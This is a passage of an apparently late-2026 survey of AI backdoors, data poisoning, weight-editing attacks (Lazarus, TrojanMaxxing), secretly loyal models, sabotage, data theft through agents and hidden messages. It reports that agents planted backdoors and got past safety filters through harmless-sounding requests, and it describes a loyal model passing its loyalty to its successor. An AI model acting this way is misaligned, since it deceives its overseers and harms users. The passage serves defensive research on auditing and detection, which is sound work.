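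Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found another way for harmless-looking data to produce a backdoor. They took poisoned examples that had little effect when a model trained on them alone, and mixed in clean examples of the same general kind. In several experiments, the clean data unexpectedly strengthened the poison's effect, and the model learned the unwanted trait but showed it only when a certain feature was present.

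The proposed explanation is that when every poisoned example involves the same task and contains the same trigger, either could account for the trait, and the model tends to associate it with the task. Adding clean examples of the task, with neither the trigger nor the trait, rules out the task, so the model associates the trait with the trigger instead. In one experiment, the poisoned examples came from a model that cheated on programming tests, and the trigger was an instruction that encouraged cheating. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when given the instruction, roughly as often as a model without this training. When only 20% of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16%.

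This effect is modest, and it appeared in small models and on data built for the purpose. It matters mainly to people who check training data, since they often judge each dataset separately. A dataset that passes such a check could still contribute to a backdoor when a developer combines it with another.

### PoisonGPT and the editing of single facts

Anyone who has a copy of a model can also change its weights directly. It is difficult to know which ones to change, because a large model has billions and random changes just make it worse. By 2022 researchers had found that they could trace a single fact to particular layers of a language model and replace that fact by making a small, calculated change to the weights there. They wanted to correct outdated or false information, but the same method can insert a falsehood.

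The company Mithril Security used it that way in 2023, in a public demonstration called PoisonGPT. Mithril edited GPT-J, the same open-weight model that WormGPT ran on, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face and showed that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. PoisonGPT was crude by current standards. It had no trigger separate from the question about the Moon, and it could only give a false answer. To make an agent take a harmful action, an attacker needs the model to write a complete command, word for word, in a form that the agent's software will accept.

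### Lazarus

Researchers at Microsoft showed in November 2026 that changing fewer than ten neurons (the network's processing units) can put hidden behaviour into a model. *Lazare, veni foras* ("Lazarus, come forth"), by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes the attack, called Lazarus. In any large model some neurons are practically dormant, so switching them off hardly affects the model's output on ordinary text. Lazarus alters a few of these so that each stays inactive until the trigger appears, and then pushes the model towards one particular token of the attacker's command. A command seven tokens long therefore needs about seven neurons.

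Even so few tokens can do a lot of damage, because a single line can make a computer download and run a program of any length. The program runs with the agent's permissions, which on many systems include access to files, passwords and the internet.

The team tested Lazarus on three open-weight models: Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. In Nemotron, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of that type, using only 23 recorded agent sessions to work out the new weights. The planted command appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Lazarus worked less well on Qwen, with a success rate of 51% using 23 recorded sessions and 84% using about 2,400. The command in these tests was harmless and only printed a line of text.

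Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks, which is nearly right. On 88 command-line tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and each of two edited versions completed 37. The models had only one attempt at each task, so chance could account for the difference. The edited versions' scores on competition mathematics were slightly lower or the same. Someone might notice the change by comparing an edited version with the original, but would see a normal model if they had only the edited one.

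The main success rates come from a fairly easy test. The researchers replayed recorded sessions and checked whether the model predicted the command, supplying the command's earlier tokens at each step. They say that letting triggered models act freely would be a better test of a complete attack. Knowing which agent software the victim uses helps the attacker, because each program expects commands in its own format. A single edit meant to work with several programs succeeded 75% of the time with one, 26% with another, and 40% with a third whose format was not in the training data.

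In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea, that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together to produce a longer output. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous but also say it came from "targeted" use, so people had evidently directed the agent to the problem. The researchers then spent months turning the idea into a general method, proving when it works, testing it and building a detector for such edits. Calculating an edit takes far less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning.

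### TrojanMaxxing

With Lazarus, human researchers developed a fixed procedure. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent design each backdoor. Their targets were five vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Each backdoor was triggered by a pattern in the image that was too faint for a person to see. Three of the models were content moderation models, which websites use to screen out violent or sexual pictures, and the agent had to make them pass any image with the pattern. The other two read documents, and the agent had to make them give a fixed false answer whenever the pattern was present.

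The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and, for the moderation models, also Claude Mythos 5.2. Each worked in a sealed environment without internet access, so it could not look up published attacks. It had the model's weights and a small set of sample images, and could submit its edits to a scoring program that returned only overall results. The agent was not allowed to use ordinary training, so it had to examine the model, form a theory of how a signal could travel from the image to the answer, change some weights, test the result and try again.

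| Target model | Purpose | Agent | Share of weights changed | Success rate with trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Moderation | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | 93–98% | $23 |
| LlavaGuard | Moderation | Mythos 5.2 | Stopped by safety filter | – | $8 |
| QwenGuard | Moderation | Opus 5.5 | 0.019% | 98–100% | $15 |
| QwenGuard | Moderation | Mythos 5.2 | 0.023% | 98–100% | $19 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Moderation | Opus 5.5 | 0.015% | 98–100% | $10 |
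| ShieldGemma 2 | Moderation | Mythos 5.2 | 0.0003% | 98–100% | $29 |
| PaliGemma | Reading documents | Opus 5.5 | 0.014% | 100% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading documents | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | 78–100% | $21 |

The cost covers use of the agent but not the researchers' own computer, which had one data-centre graphics chip. The completed runs on the moderation models took 1 to 2.5 hours. Performance on clean images barely changed in any of the models. The 78% was for Qwen2-VL reading shop receipts, and most of the failures were on tall, narrow ones. Even in these failures, the model gave a garbled version of the planted answer rather than the true one.

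The agents' solutions varied. To make ShieldGemma 2 classify a dangerous image as safe, Opus 5.5 changed the last layer, which produces the verdict. Mythos 5.2 changed the part that processes the image, so that a picture with the hidden pattern was encoded as if it were blank grey. The rest of the model then correctly classified a blank grey image as safe. Like Lazarus, most of the edits used neurons that do little on ordinary inputs.

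Dabholkar and colleagues used an AI agent to plant backdoors in five models with different designs. They first built a sealed environment, editing tools and a scoring program, chose sample images and wrote out a method for the agent to follow. Their claim that one can plant a backdoor by simply "asking an agent to do it" therefore understates the human work, although they only had to do that work once for all five models.

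The researchers presented the job as a harmless exercise in editing weights, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs. Such requests are difficult to filter because people also edit weights for good reasons. For example, an earlier team, whose work Dabholkar and colleagues build on, had GPT-6 Astra edit a small model to make it better at mathematics.

Some of these backdoors are also fragile. People often compress a downloaded model by storing its weights less precisely, so it runs on a cheaper machine. The researchers compressed six of the edited models in two ways, and only one kept its backdoor and its normal behaviour both times. Most of the others either lost the backdoor or became so bad at ordinary work that a user would probably have discarded them. An attacker could test for this in advance, but can't control what users do with the model after downloading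 it.

### Cost and skill

Planting a simple backdoor by fine-tuning is cheap too. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it cost her less than $100 and took about an hour. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, a page on the news aggregator ThreatCluster, adds that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. The replications of Sleeper Agents give no clear support for a general rule about model size, although the headline of TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* ("The cost of poisoning AI is frighteningly low") (2026) warns that larger models are more dangerous.

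One person can also put hidden behaviour into several models. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article for the security company AISLE, Mada describes putting a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs. He used a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The models behaved normally except in the situation he had chosen.

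Making a backdoor reliable takes more training than inserting one. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found that, in coding agents, a few poisoned examples were not enough to create a reliable backdoor in a modern model that had already been heavily trained. The attack worked across different software projects and several popular agent programs, but only after more elaborate training. The first stage made the model worse at its normal work, and a short period of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of what it had lost. Making a backdoor resist removal also takes more training. The Llama sleeper agents that resisted removal had been trained on tens or hundreds of millions of tokens of output, compared with Paxton-Fear's ten examples. That much training still costs far less than pretraining, and a company or a state could easily afford it.

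The skill required to put hidden behaviour into a model is falling faster than the price. Fine-tuning has been routine for years, with free tools and plenty of instructions. Editing weights directly used to require expert knowledge of how a particular model works, but in the TrojanMaxxing runs a commercial agent supplied most of that knowledge for less than $30. However, security researchers supervised the runs, and nobody in these experiments tested how far a beginner would get with the same agent.

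Every attacker also needs access to the weights. An attacker can download the weights of an open-weight model, but changing the model a company already uses requires access to the company's own copy. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that an attacker could get in through a compromised account, development system or storage system. An employee with permission to change the weights would not need to break in.

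In a laboratory, researchers plant the backdoor, know the trigger and decide when to use it. A real attacker has to persuade the right victim to adopt the model, hope that fine-tuning or compression doesn't remove the backdoor, and then get the trigger into the model's input while the model has permissions worth abusing. Each step can fail, so a 99% success rate in a test does not measure the chance that a real attack would succeed. Matsuoka's rule for such evidence is that an attack remains hypothetical until someone observes a single case that goes through every step, even if separate experiments have shown each step to be possible.

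By that standard, there is little evidence of real use. Microsoft told Pogorelec's publication that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no documented case of one especially severe scenario, in which a dormant backdoor spreads to many agents and later sets off coordinated destruction. Neither finding rules out quieter attacks, because a backdoor that works as intended gives its victims no reason to report anything.

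## Models that secretly serve someone

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, by the researcher Joe Kwon, distinguishes secret loyalties from ordinary backdoors. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, and trains it to respond that way. A secretly loyal model is instead given a principal to serve and, in the fullest version, has to work out how. It would have to know who the principal is and what they want, recognise opportunities to help, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action. Some loyalties might stay inactive until the model receives a password, but it would then reason in the same way.

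*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes three forms a loyalty can take without dramatic acts. A model could promote the principal's interests at other people's expense. It could do better work, or drop its usual restrictions, when a request seems to come from the principal. Or it could overrate the principal and trust their word too readily.

### How broadly a loyalty operates

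*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) compares secret loyalties with backdoors on two dimensions, which also distinguish one loyalty from another. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives examples of the kinds that seem most dangerous. The table compares three of them with an ordinary backdoor.

| Example | Activating circumstances | Choice of action |
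|---|---|---|
| An ordinary backdoor: a fixed phrase produces a fixed output | Narrow | Narrow |
| When the model detects that it is helping with AI safety research, it sabotages the work and passes its loyalty to the next model | Narrow | Broad |
| The model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal | Broad | Narrow |
| The model constantly looks for ways to help the principal and takes any action it judges unlikely to attract notice | Broad | Broad |

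The last kind is still hypothetical. Kwon and Alfie Lamerton lead a research stream on secret loyalties at MATS, a research training programme. The stream's description, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, describes preparing for when catastrophic loyalties "become possible in the future".

### A loyalty trained in the laboratory

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to be loyal to one politician. All three models learned equally well to encourage extreme action on the politician's behalf. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions for triggering this behavior, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user wanted to help the politician but showed no extreme intent. On everyday requests, their output stayed very close to that of the original models.

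A fourth model, trained without counterexamples, was much less precise. It showed the behaviour in 77% of the intended conversations, but also in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal. A bigger problem for an attacker is that it also encouraged extreme users who opposed the principal, in 39% of conversations. It seems to have learned something closer to encouraging extremism around the principal than to loyalty.

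### What the audits found

Lamerton and Roger then measured how often an auditor would discover the loyalty. They used only black-box methods, in which the auditor sees what goes into a model and what comes out but does not examine its weights. Five of the methods used fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue
- doing the same with a "scratchpad" that appears to be private
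- having it continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

The researchers repeated these audits with auditors at five levels of knowledge. Each percentage below is the share of 150 responses that revealed the loyalty, after a person checked the results.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
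| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus who the principal is | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing whom the model secretly served helped the auditor, but knowing only the circumstances that activated its loyalty did not. The unaltered Qwen models showed no such loyalty at any level.

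An auditor may need only one good lead, so even the small percentages at level 4 could be useful. They count single responses, and correspond to seven, five and nine genuine revelations from the three models. Recognising the genuine ones is the harder problem. An AI judge screened the responses, and across all the models in the study only 71 of the 106 it flagged were genuine. Lamerton and Roger could discard the others because they knew exactly what they had trained the models to do. A real auditor would see a mix of true and invented confessions, since models often make up hidden motives when pressed to confess.

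The team also used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic that plays a role and holds a conversation with the model. Up to level 4, it scored the trained models much the same as the unaltered ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest unaltered model, which was bad at refusing. An auditor would struggle to tell a weak model that helps any extremist from one trained to help a particular politician's supporters.

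Comparing politicians gives a clearer answer. When the researchers told Petri to test the 7-billion-parameter model for loyalty to each of four other politicians, three of Petri's four scores were higher for the real principal. The fixed prompts gave a similar result: 18% of responses revealed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. This method works well for confirming a suspicion, but finding a suspect with it takes many conversations because the auditor has to test each possible principal with each possible activating circumstance. Testing 25 principals in 40 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations.

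These results come from small samples, and zero revelations in 150 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The loyalty appeared reliably in conversations like those in the models' training data but less reliably in Petri's, which made it harder to find and would have made it less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could fix this. They did not try looking inside the models, which might work better because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in a model's internal activity.

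A later experiment trained the smallest of these models further, to widen its range of actions. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* sorts the model's responses into five kinds of help for the principal, and reports that they became more varied and included attacks on opponents' reputations for the first time. The fixed-prompt audits still found nothing at levels 1 to 3. At level 4, where the auditor knew the principal, detection rose from 10% before this training to 19% after it. The experiment covered one small model with one principal, and another AI model did nearly all the scoring. The training also rewarded variety directly, so the model did not infer on its own what the politician needed.

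### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they examined the data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. All three models learned the loyalty, with activation rates of 56% to 65%. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 to 5 for how concerning each conversation was as training data.

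| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person would have found a poisoned conversation after reading at most seven. One example should be enough to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason for a company's training data to show an assistant encouraging political violence.

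The method worked partly because the poisoned examples were blatant. Subtler loyalties, such as one that slants business advice, would presumably need less alarming examples. Even the lowest concentration was quite high, and the method's success at that level rests on one conversation. The method also requires access to the training data, which people who download an open-weight model rarely have.

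Data can also pass on a trait without mentioning it. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported on research in which models picked up traits from other models' training data, from a fondness for owls to violent tendencies, although the data contained no references to violence. Kwon describes a stronger version, Phantom Transfer, by Draganov and colleagues. They told one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and removed every overt reference to the country from its answers. Other models trained on those answers still favoured the UK, even when the filter was designed with knowledge of the attack. But nobody has shown that this method can make a model work covertly for the UK government, which is very different from naming the UK as a favourite country.

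### Can data alone create a general loyalty?

Kwon expects a general loyalty to need far more poisoned data than a backdoor, for which Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could be enough. Lamerton and Roger's work gives this some support. For comparison, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70%. The real gap is probably smaller, because many of those conversations were counterexamples, and the simple backdoor also needed about 16,000 examples before it stopped triggering by mistake.

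One reader of Kwon's article strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model can already describe the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a secret supporter would behave. The reader added that such a model was also trained on a vast amount of text by advertisers, propagandists and other people with hidden agendas, so further training only has to connect some cue to a role the model can already play, which should take little data. The inductive backdoors found by Betley and colleagues, in which a model filled in the Terminator's goals from its existing knowledge, also suggest that little data is needed.

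Kwon accepted that the model doesn't need to learn these facts, but thought it might need more data to learn a stable tendency to act on them in situations unlike any in the training set. A model that learned to help the Party's supporters in political conversations might not do anything for the Party when writing software for an American drone programme. Lamerton and Roger's models were less reliable in unfamiliar conversations, which fits Kwon's view better. But those models were fairly small and old, and a stronger model might generalise much more easily. Both sides agree that it would take an experiment to find out.

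### Three conditions for serious harm

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if an attacker can train the intended loyalty, the model can conceal it, and the model has enough ability and access to do something important for its principal. Banerjee thinks all three conditions will probably hold within a few years.

The loyalty condition could fail if the model learned something broader than the attacker intended. An attacker who wanted subtle support for North Korea might get a model that praises authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. Researchers have seen this sort of spillover in models trained only to write insecure code, which went on to say that AI should enslave humans. Banerjee nevertheless sees little evidence that spillover will stop attackers, and cites Phantom Transfer and Lamerton and Roger's models as examples of loyalties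 that stayed within their intended bounds. That evidence is limited, because one of these experiments produced only a preference, and in the other the model trained without counterexamples did spill over. As of late 2026, the condition is met for narrow loyalties, but no public demonstration has shown whether it can be met for general ones.

A narrow loyalty stays hidden because nothing in the test activates it, and the audits show that this can happen even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To hide a broad loyalty, a model would have to recognise when people might be watching and hold back. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf. Models have improved quickly since then, so this judgement may not hold for long.

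Defenders have one large advantage over people hunting human spies. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can monitor that reasoning and deny the model any private channel. Banerjee compares this to keeping a suspected spy attached to a brain scanner. The advantage would shrink if models could plan without writing anything revealing, and Banerjee doubts it would hold against a superintelligent model.

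Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which could meet the capability condition: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. Banerjee calls the second speculative and expects the third to take a long time, which leaves AI research as the most pressing. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of the research, although people still steered much of it. The capability condition is therefore partly met, and it has advanced faster than the other conditions.

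### Passing a loyalty to the next model

AI research is especially important here because a loyal model that helps build its successor could make the successor loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company tells the company's AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, and so on, until loyal systems run parts of the military and stage a coup. A later Forethought article, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, puts the danger point at the stage when AI systems are as good at AI research as human experts.

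Kwon thinks an attacker would almost always need a model's secret loyalty to pass to its successors, because a model compromised today probably won't be the one in use when AI systems hold real power. For the same reason, Banerjee expects that a secretly loyal model would do best to behave well for a long time and then quietly change its successor. The attacker would not have to do anything more.

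Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists the skills a model would need for this. The ordinary ones are junior-level programming, security and research skills, and the ability to complete a project alone, all of which late-2026 agents have. The TrojanMaxxing agents also planted backdoors in other models, but the backdoors were simple and people directed the agents.

The other skills on the list, such as exploiting gaps in oversight, falsifying records and imitating harmless activity, help a model avoid getting caught. The evidence that models have these skills is weaker. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had the technical skill but were very conspicuous, and secretly changing a successor would take far more restraint.

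The loyalty would also have to survive the rest of the successor's training. If someone inserts it nine months into a year-long run, three months of ordinary training follow, and companies keep updating their models after release. Banerjee concludes that a lasting loyalty would have to resist removal. The mixed results with sleeper agents suggest that it could, but not reliably.

Defenders also know where to look for inheritance. A loyal model could help its principal in countless small ways, but it can influence its successor only through the training data, the instructions that shape training, the weights or the development team's decisions. Kwon calls this a predictable chokepoint. A company can restrict and record access to all of these, as long as the AI systems doing the monitoring are not disloyal too.

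### Why a planted loyalty may be easier to stop

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model develops goals that nobody intended. Most of the reasons depend on there being a human attacker. People leave traces when they tamper with a model, and they risk losing their jobs or going to prison. Once a company has caught an attacker and shut them out, it can retrain the model with some confidence, whereas the cause of an accidental fault may still be there in the next run. Shutting out an attacker works less well against a state, which can send someone else.

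Banerjee raises the possibility that defenders could copy the attacker's method by planting loyalties in their own models, studying the traces and searching for the same traces in other models. Another suggestion is to monitor what people ask AI systems to do. This assumes that an attacker would use an AI system for the technical work and would have to instruct it in plain language. The TrojanMaxxing runs cast doubt on whether such monitoring would work, because the researchers' harmless-sounding instructions mostly got past the safety filters.

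A better reason for optimism is that there are few plausible principals. An accidental goal could be almost anything, but Banerjee estimates only about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, plus 500 to 2,000 lower-priority insiders. Lamerton and Roger's audits support the idea that a short list helps, since the fixed prompts worked only when the auditor knew the principal. The audits also show that, even with a short list, each test can take substantial effort and still be inconclusive.

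Customers could also compare models from different companies. One attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them, so a secretly loyal model's advice should stand out, whereas accidental misalignment might affect every company's models at once. The comparison fails if one company gets so far ahead that nobody else has a model good enough to check its work, which Banerjee considers more likely than not.

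*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a weakness specific to secretly loyal models. A model that gives its principal special treatment needs some way to recognise the principal, so an auditor could impersonate the principal and watch for a change in behaviour. The principal's needs also limit what the model can do. A model that serves a chief executive has to keep the executive alive and preserve most of what the executive cares about, whereas an AI system with some alien goal might have no use for people at all.

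The same article gives a good reason to reject the word "strictly". Accidental misalignment comes from training that is not informed by the defenders' tests, whereas an attacker can study those tests, use outside computing power and keep trying until a model passes. A loyal model's principal can also supply money, authority and legal protection, while a model with an accidental goal would start out alone. Planted loyalties are probably still easier to deter and trace, but a capable attacker could make a particular one harder to find than an accidental fault.

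## What a malicious model can do: sabotage and spying

Hidden behaviour in a chatbot does damage only if a person acts on the output. An agent can act on its own, but only through the tools and accounts its owner has given it. Matsuoka therefore judges the model together with its harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions and memory, runs its commands and holds its passwords.

### How permissions limit the damage

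Suppose a backdoor makes a model try to delete every file it can reach. The damage the same model can do depends on its access. As a chatbot with no tools, it can only write suspicious text. As an agent working on a disposable copy of a project, it can destroy the copy, which the owner can replace. As an agent with an administrator's cloud account, it could erase a company's data, and the backups too if the same account controls them.

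*Kerkoporta* makes the same point about coding agents, where a backdoor in the model matters only once someone connects the model to a harness with real privileges. It also shows that an attacker can tie a backdoor to one harness configuration, and recommends testing a model in the setup where it will run.

Many owners grant more access than necessary. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, comes with its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running commands) switched off. Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentWorm in which a single message made an OpenClaw agent save harmful instructions in its own startup file and pass them on to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, but never when the sandbox was on. The AgentWorm team examined 82 public configurations, and none had the sandbox on. AgentWorm worked through text, without changing the model's weights, but a sandbox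 would restrict a backdoored model's commands in the same way.

Tight restrictions also make agents less useful, which gives companies a reason to loosen them. CaMeL, a system that strictly controls where an agent can send data, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee.

### Why rare errors make better sabotage

Performance tests should catch the crudest sabotage, which makes a model worse at everything. But Banerjee points out that some attacks could hurt performance in real work without affecting benchmark scores. Even a developer who sees the scores fall may struggle to find the cause.

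An erratic model is a poor weapon because people stop using it or start investigating. Known sabotage by states has been more careful. Banerjee's examples are Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Few such cases are public, perhaps because the victims of the most successful operations never found out or never told anyone.

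Sabotage can be similarly hard to spot in code. Mada's five backdoored models correctly fixed every security bug in his tests. They also added one harmless extra line, usually a few lines into the function, to every fix for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and to none of the fixes for other software. The kernel fixes included 463 tests on files the models had not seen in training. A reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the change. But the added line was always the same, and Mada did not test whether a model could learn to write a different, working security flaw for each file as reliably.

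*FloatDoor* (2026) did test real flaws. Its backdoor activates on one type of computer and stays inactive on another, such as the one a tester uses. Before the harmful training, the model wrote vulnerable code 11.8% of the time on a set of difficult programming tasks. The training raised this by about 37 percentage points on the target computer and about 4 on the tester's.

A saboteur could hide a small increase over that 11.8%, but a jump to 49% is too big to hide from anyone who tests on the right computer. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would usually detect the jump by running about 20 tasks on a clean model and 20 on the altered one. Detecting an increase of only two percentage points would take about 4,400 tasks on each.

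Rare errors also make intent harder to prove. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people looked for sabotage in records of AI research. Their instructions defined sabotage as a deliberate action that leads an experiment to the wrong main result, for example through a poor design, a bug or selective reporting. Honest researchers make these mistakes too. The auditors struggled to catch the sabotage, even though they had AI assistance and knew what they were looking for.

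A model that rarely inserts flaws is harder to detect, but it gives the attacker fewer flaws to exploit. The choice of trigger involves a similar trade-off. Banerjee doubts that the imagined coding agent that sabotages all American software would get through testing before release, because its trigger would appear so often. An obscure trigger is easier to hide but affects only the projects that contain it. It would suit an attacker who has already broken into a particular company and can put the trigger there.

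### Slanted analysis

A model can also do harm without tools, by giving bad advice. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a model could lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, or tilt policy briefings towards a foreign government's interests. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, so many officials could be exposed to the same slant.

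A narrow bias in a model's expert judgement is harder to find than a broad political one, because there may be no agreed answer to compare the model's with. An estimate of a country's missile production that is 10% too low still looks reasonable. This kind of sabotage is still hypothetical. Banerjee knows of no successful attempt to give a model a meaningful political bias by poisoning its pretraining data.

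### Robots

A robot that follows a bad plan can injure someone. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in New York studied robots that send a request such as "make coffee" to a language model and receive a list of steps to carry out. They left the language model unchanged and put the backdoor into a small set of additional learned numbers that adapt a general model to one robot's job. A robotics company might well buy such an add-on from someone else.

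The researchers tested seven language models, each with two triggers. When a request contained a trigger, the models' attack scores, which measure how many of the harmful steps they produced, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The score gives partial credit, so a plan in which the robot finds and picks up a knife but doesn't cut anyone's hand counts as two-thirds of a success. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the plans were free of harmful steps.

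The team also ran plans for six ordinary household tasks in a simulator, without triggers. On average, all five models tested did slightly better with the backdoor than without it, but success on individual tasks sometimes changed a lot. One model's success rate fell from 97% to 62% on working at a computer and rose from 5% to 51% on watching television. An owner with a clean version for comparison might notice such changes.

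The attack's success rates come from written plans. The team also demonstrated the attack on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, but gave no success rate for the demonstration. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) covered the demonstration when the university publicised the work in October 2026. It also described the team's defence, PROTEA, which checks each planned step against what the robot has already done. The university did not say how often PROTEA catches a harmful plan.

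An attacker would still need to get the trigger into the robot's instructions. The robot's hardware also limits the harm it can do. A robot that cannot pick up a knife, or that stops when a separate sensor detects a hand, cannot carry out the plan.

### Spying through an agent

Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all be true for an agent to leak a secret: the agent can read the secret, the trigger appears, the agent has the authority to act, a route to the outside is open, and someone at the other end can receive the data. Blocking any one condition prevents the leak.

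In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built agents that met all five conditions. When triggered, an agent read what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server, disguised as a routine search for information. The server's reply looked relevant but prompted the agent to get more information from the user, so the leak grew as the conversation went on. According to Matsuoka, the backdoor activated more than 94% of the time in three open-weight models and lowered their scores on an ordinary benchmark by less than 1%. The users were invented and the tools ran in a sandbox. The attack requires one agent that can both read private records and contact outside addresses, and a company can avoid giving an agent both abilities.

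Users may see no sign of such a theft. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which agents behaved correctly until a chosen year and then sent out login details alongside their normal work. They sent the details in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their answers. But software that monitored the agents' use of tools could catch the theft, because the agents still had to use a tool to send the details.

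A model without tools can leak a little information through its wording. In TrojanStego, also described by Matsuoka, models hid a 32-bit secret, about the size of four typed characters, in ordinary-looking text. The receiver recovered it 87% of the time from one answer and more than 97% by comparing three. This method is very slow and works only if the attacker can see the text.

### Stealing a company's fine-tuning data

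A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model often uses private examples, such as customers' questions or internal documents. Whoever released the original model may be able to recover those examples later.

In an early demonstration, Feng and Tramèr (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024) altered a model so that some of its neurons became "data traps". When a training example with numerical form *x* activates a neuron, training changes the neuron's weights by *g* × *x*, for some number *g*, and changes another number, its bias, by *g*. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*. Thousands of later changes would normally blur this record, but a data trap is designed to shut off after its first example, which preserves the record until the end of training.

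Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of examples this way from an image model and a text model. The pictures were grey but recognisable, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect. The method had serious limits. It worked on models that sort inputs into categories, and only when the victim retrained all the weights. The traps also made the models less accurate, and the thief needed the fine-tuned weights for the main attack. Using queries alone, the researchers recovered images from a much simpler network.

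A year later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that an attacker could recover a company's private data from its chatbot just by using it. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to repeat questions from its training data when it receives a special instruction. A company then fine-tunes the model on private data and opens the resulting chatbot to the public. When the attacker gives the instruction, the chatbot repeats the company's questions, because the earlier training also works on the new data. Several popular training tools make this possible because, by default, they train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers.

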